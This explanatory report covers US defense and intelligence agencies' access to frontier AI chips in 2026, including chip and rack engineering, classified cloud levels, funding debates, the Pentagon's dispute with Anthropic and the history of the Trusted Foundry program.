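# Trusted Government Access to Frontier AI Hardware and the US Position in AI Chips

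## What is frontier AI hardware, and what does trusted access mean?

Frontier AI hardware is the newest generation of AI accelerators (processors built for the arithmetic of AI models), together with the memory, networking, power and cooling they need. US defense and intelligence agencies want a dependable supply of it but did not have one in May 2026. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies that work on classified networks could not properly test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on those networks, which had too few of the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips that those versions need. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy more, according to New York Times reporting that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Congress still had to vote on the money, and even with it the agencies faced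 a long wait for data centers that could hold the chips.

### How an AI chip gets made

An accelerator begins as a circuit design, which engineers at a company such as Nvidia create in software and save as a very large file. Nvidia has no factory for making chips, so it sends the file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others.

The foundry makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon about 30 centimeters across. Its machines print the circuit onto the wafer with light, layer by layer, over months, and a saw then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. Only a handful of plants can do this at the leading edge, meaning with the most advanced processes in volume production at the time. The printing machines can expose only a limited area in one shot, which limits the size of a die. Nvidia's current accelerator, Rubin, uses two dies of the maximum size to get around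 this limit, as Wccftech reported in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing, compared with 208 billion in Blackwell.

Other companies make the memory. An AI model is mostly an enormous table of numbers, called parameters, and the processor has to read a large part of that table for every word the model produces. If the numbers arrive too slowly, the processor sits idle. High-bandwidth memory delivers them faster by stacking memory dies and mounting the stacks right beside the processor. Each Rubin accelerator has eight stacks, which hold 288 gigabytes in total. Nvidia originally quoted a reading speed of 22 terabytes per second, but its product page listed 19.2 in late November 2026, which is still more than twice Blackwell's 8.

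Advanced packaging joins processor dies and memory stacks into one working unit. A bad joint can ruin two finished dies and eight finished stacks at once. Server makers then mount two Rubin accelerators and one general-purpose processor on a board, put two boards in a tray, and slide 18 trays into a cabinet called a rack, which goes into a data center. A shortage at any of these stages delays everything after it. Nvidia reported in its annual report for fiscal 2026 that its supply chain was still mainly in Asia, though it was expanding into the US and Latin America.

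### Why the rack matters more than the chip

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack it was selling in late November 2026, holds 72 Rubin accelerators and 36 general-purpose processors. Nvidia says it has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory and up to 54 terabytes of slower, ordinary memory.

Putting many accelerators in one rack helps because the largest models don't fit on a single chip. Nvidia's projections for the rack use a model with 10 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that model takes up 10 terabytes, or the fast memory of about 35 accelerators, not counting the memory needed to store the conversation. The model therefore has to be split across many chips, which must exchange data constantly. This traffic is heaviest for "mixture-of-experts" models, which consist of many sub-networks and send each fragment of text to a few of them, often on different chips. Each accelerator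 can exchange data with any of the other 71 in the rack at 3 terabytes per second, while its share of the network leading out of the rack is 0.45 terabytes per second. Software can therefore treat the whole rack as a single large accelerator, which works much less well with 72 accelerators scattered around a building.

Google's TPU accelerators worked at rack scale before Nvidia's previous rack, the Blackwell NVL72, according to Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the chip newsletter SemiAnalysis. Nvidia nonetheless calls the NVL72 the first design of this kind. The analysis also counts Amazon's Trainium 3 and AMD's Helios as rivals that are catching up. If all four companies have ended up building racks, the shift is probably due to the models rather than Nvidia's marketing.

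This hardware is hard to power because each rack needs far more than the roughly 10 kilowatts an ordinary server rack draws. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin accelerators, which works out at 180 kilowatts per rack, about what 150 American homes use on average. That figure assumes a very large site built to Nvidia's own design. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's plans for such sites, allow for 227 kilowatts of cooling per rack. They also allow for 5 megawatts per 16 racks including networking, storage and cooling equipment, or over 300 kilowatts per rack.

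Fans cannot remove that much heat. Nvidia cooled the Blackwell systems with a mix of liquid and air, but it cools the Rubin rack entirely with liquid. The water can enter at up to 45°C, so sites in many climates can release the heat outdoors without refrigeration. Nvidia also sells Rubin in eight-accelerator machines that fit standard racks with conventional power supplies, but a rack filled with eight of these machines needs about 225 kilowatts, based on figures in Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. Buyers can avoid the power problem only by spreading the machines across more racks, and then they lose the 72-way connection. Buying frontier hardware therefore requires buying or renting a building with the right electrical supply and plumbing.

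### Classified networks and the rooms that hold them

Intelligence agencies also need data centers that can handle classified work. A classified network is a government network for secret information, physically separate from the public internet. Amazon Web Services runs most of the agencies' classified cloud in data centers that are separate from its commercial ones, so an analyst on a top-secret network can't use a new rack in Amazon's ordinary cloud.

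The Pentagon sorts cloud systems into Impact Levels by how sensitive their data is and how much harm its loss would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency sets the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover unclassified data of rising sensitivity (there is no Level 3), and Level 6 covers data classified up to secret. To host Level 6 data, a company must first have a government contract. It must run the service on dedicated machines in a facility approved for classified work, as a closed enclave that users reach through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network. Federal agencies may share these machines if software keeps the agencies separate, but any other customers must be on physically separate hardware. Azure Government Secret, for example, meets this standard and runs from three accredited regions more than 500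 miles apart, with cleared US citizens operating it, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

Impact Level 7 is less clearly defined. DISA's rules stop at secret and leave anything higher to other policies and to the intelligence agencies' own approved clouds. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes level 7 as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. In May 2026, the War Department (a name the Pentagon has officially used since September 2025) announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it had made deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to bring their AI to Impact Levels 6 and 7. It gave no date for when the models would run there.

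Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence that people need more than a secret or top-secret clearance to see, usually because it could expose a source or method. *ICD 705*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, allows people to process, store, use or discuss it only inside an accredited facility, called a SCIF. A secure facility can be a room, a building or some other space, and the Pentagon or an intelligence agency must accredit it before anyone uses it long-term for classified work, according to a Society of American Military Engineers briefing, SAME (2024). If an AI system handles this kind of intelligence, its rack and the power lines and water pipes that feed it go inside the accredited space.

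### What people mean by "trusted access"

People use the phrase for at least four different things, and a piece of hardware can do well on one and badly on another.

**Integrity** means that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Someone could in principle alter a circuit at the foundry, load malicious software at the server maker, or swap a part in shipping. There are many parts to check. Nvidia counts 1,296 of its own chips and memory stacks in a single Vera Rubin rack, not including the power supplies and pumps.

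**Confidentiality** means keeping the work secret. Locked rooms and isolated networks provide most of the protection. Encryption protects stored data, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to compute with it, and whoever controls the machine at that moment might read it. To prevent this, Nvidia seals off the whole rack as one protected zone, and the hardware produces a cryptographic proof of its state that the customer can check before sending anything in. The customer still has to trust Nvidia, and the proof might not reveal a circuit altered before the chip left the foundry. When the government orders a chip of its own design, confidentiality also covers the design, which the foundry sees.

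Trusted access also includes **availability**, meaning that the government can get the hardware when it needs it, including in a crisis. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), a study that Congress requested, reports that Pentagon orders set the pace of progress in the industry's early decades. Now the leading chip firms do not seek the Pentagon's business and sometimes avoid it, because the orders are small, procurement is slow and the security rules are a burden. The Pentagon also can't afford its own state-of-the-art plant, so it has to use production lines that exist for commercial customers.

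**Control** means that no outsider can switch the hardware off or dictate its use. A recent dispute over control involved a model rather than a chip. Noury reported in Military Times that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done so to an American firm. Anthropic sued, and the case was still open at the start of May. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner. A company that supplies a service can attach conditions to it, but a chip maker has less control over a processor that an agency owns. In a locked room with no internet connection, the processor keeps running even if its maker objects, at least until it needs a repair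 or a software update.

In official usage, "trusted", said of a chip or a supplier, refers to protection against tampering and the protection of sensitive designs, while "assured access" means getting working hardware when it's needed. The Pentagon's 2022 vision for microelectronics called for both: "guaranteed, long-term access to measurably secure microelectronics". DISA's code for an Impact Level 6 approval, however, is H-H-x, for high confidentiality and high integrity, with an x where a grade for availability would go. An agency that needs the service to stay up has to write that into the contract. DISA also uses "availability" to mean only uptime, not whether the provider can get new chips.

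### Three cases

An Nvidia accelerator designed in California and made in Taiwan meets some requirements of trusted access better than others. Confidentiality is fairly strong because the design is Nvidia's secret rather than the government's, the foundry never sees the agency's data, and a chip in a closed room has no obvious way to send anything out. Control is also good if the agency owns the machine. Integrity is harder to establish because the buyer did not watch the chip being made and has to infer its soundness from tests and records. Availability is the weakest because a war or blockade around Taiwan would cut off the supply of new racks, though existing ones would keep running.

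The National Academies committee wrote that most of the advanced commercial chips the Pentagon needs come from foreign-owned plants abroad, and that this "prevents DoD use under current policies." That seems to conflict with a $9 billion plan to fill classified data centers with Nvidia hardware. The most likely explanation is that the rules apply mainly to chips made specially for the military, since the committee also urged the Pentagon to revise policies that restrict it from making custom chips in commercial plants. Ordinary commercial processors in a rented cloud seem to be allowed.

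A rented cloud does better on paper. At Impact Level 6, outside assessors have checked its security, and DISA wants the Pentagon alone to hold the encryption keys for its stored data. Its weakness is control, because DISA says the provider of a cloud service dictates the technology and the operating procedures. That includes which accelerators it installs, and when. The provider could also change owners, so DISA wants six months' notice of any possible change to give users time to get their data out. An agency can regain some control by paying for a private copy of the provider's cloud on military premises and setting the terms itself. Renting doesn't avoid the previous problem, though, because the provider's accelerators come from the same foundries.

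The last case is an old chip from an accredited domestic plant, the kind the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry program has long supplied. It does well on all four counts. The government has vetted the plant and its workers, no foreign power sits between the factory and the customer, and nobody outside can turn the chip off. But it can't run a frontier model at a useful speed. That may not matter for a missile or a radio, but it rules the chip out for the agencies in the May 2026 story. The National Academies committee thought that worries about supply-chain security were pushing the Pentagon years, or even decades, behind the state of the art. It wanted the Pentagon to become a "fast follower" that adopts commercial chips as soon as they go on sale, and it acknowledged that this means accepting more risk than the Pentagon has historically tolerated and then working to reduce it.

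## Why do defense and intelligence agencies need the newest AI chips?

The shortage became public on May 22, 2026, when the New York Times reported the secret $9 billion request. According to the Times story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were partly responsible because they hadn't set aside enough money in earlier years for facilities that could run the newest chips. By 2026 they also had to compete with AI companies for the chips. Part of the $9 billion is for sites with the power and liquid cooling needed for Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's pairing of a general-purpose processor with Blackwell accelerators.

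Without waiting for Congress to act on its request, the administration was also reprogramming $800 million that Congress had already approved for other purposes, to get computing capacity sooner. The Times relied on unnamed current and former officials. A White House spokesman complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not specifically deny the request.

To use the newest ChatGPT, the NSA needed a separate deal with OpenAI as well as new chips, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

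### What Congress has done with the request

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Congress had approved the $9 billion. Two committees have written bills that might relate to it, but both are authorization bills, which set policy and spending limits. The money comes from separate appropriations bills.

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill 14–3 on May 20, two days before the Times story. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the funding amounts in a classified annex that senators can read. The public sections on AI mostly cover rules and research, such as labels for AI output that informs lethal targeting, and none covers buying chips.

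The House committee passed its version on July 20. Its summary lists "significantly increasing funding for expanded access and use of frontier AI models" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). That item mentions models but not hardware, and Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) found no further details on funding in the unclassified text. In the bill, the committee complains that a significant amount of intelligence funding never appears in the budget documents that agencies send to the committees.

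The published totals don't settle it either. Congress appropriated $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, in fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The $9 billion would be more than a tenth of that. The administration requested $81.9 billion for fiscal 2027, the same as its 2026 request, and a new item that large would be hard to fit into a flat request. The separate Military Intelligence Program may have more room, since it got $31 billion in 2026 and the request for 2027 is $50 billion. The chip money could be in that request, added later, or spread over several years. These are guesses based on the totals.

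Any new money also depends on a slow budget process. Congress faced a shutdown deadline of December 11 and was likely to pass another stopgap bill, which generally holds agencies to the previous year's spending. The White House asked for exemptions for munitions, missile defense, a battleship and submarines, according to Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts, Trump Battleship*. AI chips are not among the items listed in the article, though a secret request might not appear on a public list.

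The Pentagon has its own, larger request of $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The request was part of a reconciliation package, a bill the Senate can pass by simple majority outside annual appropriations. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations panel, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation.

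### How the NSA kept using Anthropic's model

While the agencies waited for chips, the NSA used Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic had limited its April 2026 release to a small group of organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos runs more efficiently on the newest chips but also works on the previous generation, which the agencies had. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA to keep using Mythos as a way around the shortage.

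In May officials were finalizing a classified contract covering the Mythos model. It left out the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of the technology and barred use of the model on Americans' data. The intelligence agencies could easily accept the ban, since the law already restricts how they collect information on Americans. By August the NSA was testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, according to a second Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried. One recently departed senior official said that cutting off the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

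On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a formal finding against Anthropic, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and it got opposite results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why. On August 27, a federal court in California set aside the designation under one law because that law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic was enforcing contract terms in good faith. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, 2–1. That law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, regardless of motive.

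On that reading, the Pentagon could in principle use the label against nearly any AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the designation was still in force in mid-November.

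The Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Anthropic's models by then. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10 that about 90% of classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, the Palantir software that helps the military choose targets, had switched months earlier. Michael said its users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision, so his comparison may be somewhat biased, but it does suggest that some newer versions of ChatGPT had reached the Pentagon's operational systems by September.

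Michael also repeated his view that the Pentagon shouldn't rely on a single company. That's sensible, but it adds to the Pentagon's hardware needs. The ban probably made its chip shortage worse, because the Pentagon gave up a supplier whose best model could run on older chips and turned partly to one whose newest models, at least in May, needed Grace Blackwell chips.

### The argument for assured access

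The case for an assured supply of the newest hardware depends on four claims:

1. Newer models can do important work for the agencies that older models can't.
2. Newer models need newer hardware.
3. Classified work can't move to commercial data centers.
4. The agencies can't buy capacity at the moment they need it.

If all four are true, the agencies have to buy early, for their own closed facilities, before they know exactly what they will use the machines for. Otherwise, they have a cheaper option, such as keeping their old chips or renting new ones in a crisis.

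### Do newer models matter to the work?

The best evidence that defense and intelligence agencies need the newest AI chips comes from hacking. In June an official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems within hours (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had said, citing the head of the NSA, that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official cautioned that finding a flaw within hours doesn't mean the model could exploit it in that time. The AP story gives no result for an older model on the same systems, so the gain from using a newer one is unclear. The NSA evidently thought the gain was large, since it kept Mythos through the Pentagon's ban, though it also had few alternatives that ran on its chips.

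The evidence that agencies need the newest chips is thinner for the rest of their work. Analysts use AI to sift through enormous amounts of material and find intercepts that people missed. The NSA's cybersecurity chief said the tools speed up work that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*). This is a reason to use AI, but an older or smaller model might do much of the same sorting. Nobody has published a comparison of old and new models on real intelligence work.

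Some security professionals doubt that having the best model matters even for hacking. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders wrote to the administration in June that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and weaponizing flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones. They may well be right about finding individual flaws. But getting through a whole network takes many steps, and one failure can end the attempt, so a small advantage at each step could make a large difference overall. If an attack took 20 steps, a model that got each one right 95% of the time would finish about 36% of its attempts, while one that got each right 90% of the time would finish about 12%.

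The hacking evidence alone doesn't justify a very large purchase. Hacking requires some machines that can run the best model, but perhaps not $9 billion worth. High-volume work such as reading intercepts could need far more machines, though the case for the newest models is weakest for that work.

The agencies' spending is some evidence that they value AI. According to the August Times report, the Pentagon, CIA, NSA and others had already spent billions on AI for weapons that need less human control, and on testing whether an enemy's AI could get into military networks or crack nuclear codes. The report doesn't break down the spending between weapons and testing, and the money may not have gone to the newest models.

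### Do newer models need newer chips?

Defense and intelligence agencies only partly need the newest AI chips, because older ones can also hold large models. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes, which is too little for the model. Two servers can hold it with 0.28 terabytes to spare. A rack of 72 newer Blackwell accelerators has about 13.4 terabytes, which leaves about 12.4 terabytes free.

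The spare memory matters because the system also has to store data about every conversation in progress. Suppose that a long one takes 10 gigabytes:

| | Two H100 servers | Nine H100 servers | One Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 16 | 72 | 72 |
| Fast memory (terabytes) | 1.28 | 5.76 | 13.4 |
| Free after loading the model | 0.28 | 4.76 | 12.4 |
| Long conversations at once | 28 | 476 | 1,240 |
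| Conversations per accelerator | 1.8 | 6.6 | 17 |

The chips have to read roughly everything in their memory once to produce the next fragment of text in every conversation. This takes an H100 about 24 milliseconds when its memory is full. A Blackwell accelerator takes about 23, because it has more than twice the memory and reads it more than twice as fast. When both systems are full, each user therefore gets up to about 42 fragments a second on either one, but the rack serves 1,240 users at that speed and the two servers serve 28.

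Per accelerator, that is nearly ten times as many users. If a Blackwell accelerator cost three times as much to run as an H100, each answer would still cost less than a third as much. The operator can also serve fewer users at higher speed. With only 28 conversations loaded, the rack could read the required 1.28 terabytes in about 2 milliseconds, though other limits would keep it well below that rate. A secure room also has a limited electrical supply. Two H100 servers draw up to about 20 kilowatts and a Blackwell rack draws about 120, so the rack serves roughly seven times as many conversations per kilowatt.

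These figures somewhat overstate the rack's advantage, because the model fills most of the memory in two H100 servers. With nine servers, which have the same number of accelerators as the rack, the gap per accelerator shrinks to about 2.6 times. But H100s exchange data at 0.9 terabytes per second inside a server and only about 0.1 between servers, so spreading a model across nine servers would widen the gap again somewhat. Engineers can also store the model at half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality, and then it fits on a single H100 server with room for 14 conversations.

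Older chips can run a trillion-parameter model, slowly or expensively, and Mythos is a frontier model that still works on them. The newest ChatGPT versions may require Grace Blackwell because OpenAI has models much larger than one trillion parameters. A 10-trillion-parameter model would need 16 H100 servers just to load, but it would still fit in one Blackwell rack. Or OpenAI may have written its software for the rack and not want to maintain a slower version for a few government customers. In that case the requirement is commercial rather than physical, but either way an agency has to meet it unless it switches to another company's model.

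Some newer models therefore need newer hardware, while for others its main advantage is lower cost. Older chips might be good enough for a handful of specialists testing a hacking tool, but probably not for thousands of analysts.

### Can classified work go to commercial data centers?

Agencies could work on some problems on unclassified networks, which use the public internet and commercial data centers, but former intelligence officials told the Times that this risked exposing classified information. An analyst who asks a model about a specific flaw in a particular foreign radar reveals what the agency is working on to anyone who can read the query.

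But a lot of government work isn't secret, and the newest models are easier to get for that work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers about a month after their public release, through a service the government had authorized for its agencies, according to Defense One (2026). The Pentagon also has its own unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which offers several companies' models. When these tools disappoint, the cause may have nothing to do with chips. One official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to GenAI.mil having no way to build AI agents, connect other software or work inside an email inbox.

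Some hacking research could also move, since researchers can practice on simulated networks that contain no secrets. This reasoning does not extend to using the results against a real target. An NSA official has said that the agency is in talks with developers of the most advanced models about testing them, and according to ExecutiveGov, access could include a service hosted by the developer.

Other work can't leave closed networks, even when it is routine. The Senate committee supports the CIA's use of AI to speed up declassification of the records of the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate investigation of intelligence abuses. Those records are secret until someone has reviewed them, so a model has to read them on a classified machine, though it probably doesn't have to be the newest model. The claim that classified work can't move holds up well, but it covers less of the government's demand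 for AI than the $9 billion figure might suggest.

### Could the agencies buy capacity when they need it?

Defense and intelligence agencies probably couldn't get computing capacity for classified work quickly, even with the money in hand. They would face a long wait for classified data centers, security approvals would add to the delay, and companies can't quickly convert a commercial site. The commercial market had little capacity to spare anyway. Anthropic had suffered outages and at times rationed use of Claude during peak hours.

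An AI supercomputer can take about two years to plan and build, which is a long wait in a war or even in a dispute with a supplier. The National Academies committee traces the supercomputer Microsoft announced in 2020 to decisions the company made in 2018. The Pentagon would have had to start at about the same time to have its own machine, but it chose to study the technology and fund various small projects instead. The committee wanted the Pentagon to use commercial AI but also to ensure "a reliable supply during times of need".

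Much of the case for buying early comes from people who would benefit from it. OpenAI cites the Times story in a letter urging the government to set up a strategic reserve of compute, modeled on the national oil reserve. Nvidia would sell the chips, and Amazon would probably house many of them in its classified cloud. The anonymous officials may also have wanted the request to succeed. These interests are a good reason to distrust any particular number, and nobody has published the calculation behind the $9 billion.

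The shortage looks real, even without relying on sellers' claims. The administration moved $800 million out of other programs, and Wiles let the NSA keep a supplier that the Pentagon was fighting in court. Officials would have had little reason to do either if they could have bought more capacity.

Buying early also has a drawback that its advocates mention less. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, and it was selling Rubin racks by late November. The Blackwell racks that the agencies wanted in May could therefore be a generation old before anyone has built a classified room for them. OpenAI argues that this calls for more than a one-time request. The yearly releases could equally be a reason to spend first on power, cooling and accredited space, which can outlast several generations of chips if the rooms have capacity for the next one.

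## How did the government get trusted chips before the AI boom?

Before the AI boom, the Pentagon and the NSA worried mainly about custom chips designed for one particular weapon or code machine. They first made these chips in a government plant, then paid IBM to make them. Since 2015 they have relied mainly on GlobalFoundries, a US-based foundry that took over IBM's plants.

### When the military was the main customer

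The American companies Texas Instruments and Fairchild produced the first integrated circuits in 1958, and the military and NASA were the main buyers for much of the next decade. By the usual estimates, the government bought every integrated circuit made in the US in 1962 and a little over a third by value in 1968. The Pentagon also took risks that commercial buyers wouldn't. According to the National Academies committee, the Pentagon encouraged contractors to build new devices into weapons before anyone was sure they were reliable.

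Demand for chips in consumer products then outgrew military demand. By 2021 governments accounted for about 2% of chip demand, while computers and communications equipment accounted for 56%, according to NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), a briefing at a defense industry conference. The Pentagon's share must have been smaller, since the 2% includes civilian agencies.

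The Pentagon helped build a chip industry that no longer needs it. It funded early chip-design software and a service that let universities and companies have their designs made in someone else's plant. This grew into the modern foundry business that Nvidia relies on.

### The NSA's own plant

In 1983 the NSA needed classified chips, but the companies that could make them didn't want to follow its security rules or meet its delivery schedules, so the agency decided to build a plant, the Special Processing Laboratory. Construction ran from 1986 to 1990 and cost about $125 million, including equipment, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995). National Semiconductor, a commercial chip maker, supplied the technology and ran the plant until January 1991, when the NSA took over.

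The auditors found that the NSA wasn't using the plant fully and blamed managers for not considering it for unclassified chips. But demand was small. The auditors estimated that the Pentagon bought fewer than 8,000 custom chips in fiscal 1993. The real number was probably higher, because offices that bought whole circuit boards usually didn't know which chips were on them.

The Pentagon also tried to make chip plants smaller. With Texas Instruments, it spent about $86 million on methods for producing custom chips in small batches, aiming for a plant that would cost only $30 million. An Air Force repair center in Sacramento asked for money to buy one. The center's purchases for fiscal 1993 came to about 200 custom chips for $250,000, or $1,250 each. The small plant could make 50,000 chips a year, so the center would have used it for only about a day and a half a year. Chip plants could then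 become obsolete in about three years. At its 1993 rate, the center would have needed about 600 chips in that time, so the plant would have cost $50,000 per chip before running costs. The Pentagon refused the request, and none of the organizations that had once seemed interested planned to buy such a plant.

The NSA's plant eventually closed too. It had become obsolete, and without commercial customers it cost too much to run and upgrade, according to Glum's *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (2024), a history of the government's efforts published by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies.

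### The deal with IBM

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defense secretary, issued a strategy for trusted chips, and the Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry program to carry it out. In 2004 they began paying IBM under two contracts, one for access to its production lines and one for security.

The access contract included shared wafers. A foundry prints a chip using masks, which are glass plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. A full set is expensive, but several projects can put their designs side by side on one set and split the cost. This makes it practical to order a few dozen chips.

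IBM was the only American company that could meet the government's needs for trusted leading-edge chips, according to *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon's strategy dealt with tampering and leaks but not with the chance that IBM would leave the business. The Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside advisers, had warned in 2005 that the Pentagon had "no overall vision" of its future chip needs and had called for urgent action.

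### How accreditation works

Around 2006, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon office in California, began accrediting other companies, mostly for older kinds of chips. DMEA certifies that a company can do a particular kind of work securely at a particular site, but it doesn't certify the chips themselves. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* lists design, mask making, manufacturing, later wafer processing, packaging and testing. DMEA also accredits brokers and companies that combine several customers' designs on one wafer.

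The Trusted Foundry Program's *Accredited Suppliers* (2017), for example, lists GlobalFoundries' Vermont plant as accredited to make masks and wafers, process the wafers further and act as a broker, but not to package or test chips. A General Dynamics site in Minnesota was accredited only to design chips and act as a broker.

To qualify, a site needs security clearances for its buildings and staff, controls on its manufacturing processes, and a plan for tracking everything it handles. It must also undergo internal and external audits, according to NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024).

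The tracking plan covers the "chain of custody". Suppose the Army wants a custom chip for a radio. An accredited design company sends the design to an accredited mask maker, which sends the masks to an accredited foundry, and so on through packaging and testing. Each company records who handled the masks, wafers or chips and what they did with them, and keeps the items in sight while people work on them. The Army can arrange each step itself or hire an accredited broker to do it. If an unaccredited company does one step, someone there could alter or copy the chip, even if every other company was careful.

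The highest level of accreditation is Category 1A, but not every order in a Category 1A plant needs that treatment. Depending on the program, GlobalFoundries offers its ordinary commercial security, handling that meets export-control rules, or full Category 1A treatment, Semiconductor Digest reported when the company won its 2023 contract. Glum says trusted production can handle information classified up to secret.

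He also says that no known malicious part had come from an accredited supplier in more than 15 years. This is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because a well-hidden change might never be found. It also doesn't show whether unaccredited plants would have done worse.

### IBM sells and GlobalFoundries stops

IBM announced in October 2014 that it would hand its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, and the deal closed in July 2015. The plants were losing money, so IBM paid GlobalFoundries to take them. GlobalFoundries had major investors from the United Arab Emirates, and the change to foreign ownership voided the security clearances at both plants the program used.

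The government committee that reviews foreign takeovers allowed the sale on conditions, including that a board of approved US citizens oversee the American business. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (2016), the record of a workshop, reports that GlobalFoundries also promised to keep providing the processes covered by the existing contract until at least 2018 and to give notice before shutting down a line. The Pentagon worked on letting weapons programs stock up on all the chips they would ever need. Mak told Congress that there was no near-term alternative to the plants. At the workshop, Kerry Bernstein of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said that for advanced processes "the trusted foundry era is over".

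Chip makers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes, though the labels no longer match the size of anything on the chip. In 2017 the Pentagon's one trusted source of advanced chips was limited to 32 nanometers and above, but officials hoped to use leading-edge processes at several companies by 2019, according to *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017). In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided not to develop any process more advanced than 12 nanometers, because doing so would have cost billions of dollars. That decision doesn't seem to have broken the company's promise, which covered only processes already under contract.

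The Pentagon couldn't easily move to another foundry. The most advanced chips were now made in Taiwan and South Korea, and DMEA accredited only companies owned and operating in the US, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. GlobalFoundries had kept its place because of the special board, and in principle TSMC or Samsung might have accepted a similar arrangement for a plant in the US. But they had little reason to do so for such a small customer.

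In May 2020 a senior official in the Pentagon's research office said that this way of buying custom chips had failed. The official wanted to buy from ordinary commercial plants and look for evidence that the chips were sound.

### Why a military order can't support a modern plant

The most advanced plants now cost tens of billions of dollars, and the National Academies committee says they stay state of the art for only three to five years. A $20 billion plant that lasts four years and processes 240,000 wafers a year would cost $5 billion a year, or about $21,000 per wafer, before materials and wages. If each wafer holds 100 good chips, the plant would add about $210 to the cost of each chip.

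Design is the other big cost. The committee says a complex chip takes 300 to 400 engineers. If 350 engineers work for two years and each costs $250,000 a year, the design costs $175 million.

| Cost per chip | 5,000 military chips from a dedicated plant | 5,000 military chips from a shared plant | 5 million commercial chips from a shared plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | $1,000,000 | $210 | $210 |
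| Design | $35,000 | $35,000 | $35 |
| Total | $1,035,000 | $35,210 | $245 |

The military order takes up 50 wafers, or less than two hours of the plant's output. A plant that makes only military chips is therefore extremely expensive, which is roughly what the NSA and the Sacramento repair center found on a smaller scale. Sharing a commercial plant almost eliminates that cost but doesn't reduce the cost of design. My figures for salaries, wafers and chip size are rough, but the gap is too large for better figures to change the conclusion.

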